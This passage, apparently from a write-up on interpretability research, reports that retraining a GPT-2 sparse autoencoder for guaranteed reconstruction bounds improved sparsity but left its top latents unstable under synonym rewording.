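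Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to keep its reconstruction error small for every input in a region around each sentence. This reduced the guaranteed upper bound on the error by about 90% and the average number of active latents by 81%, to 13.9. Yet only two or three of the 20 most active latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording, so greater sparsity and more reliable reconstruction did not make the latents stable.

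Some of this instability probably comes from the language model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements, and an accurate description of its activations should reflect such changes. Whatever the cause, developers should choose and test latents on several wordings of the same content.
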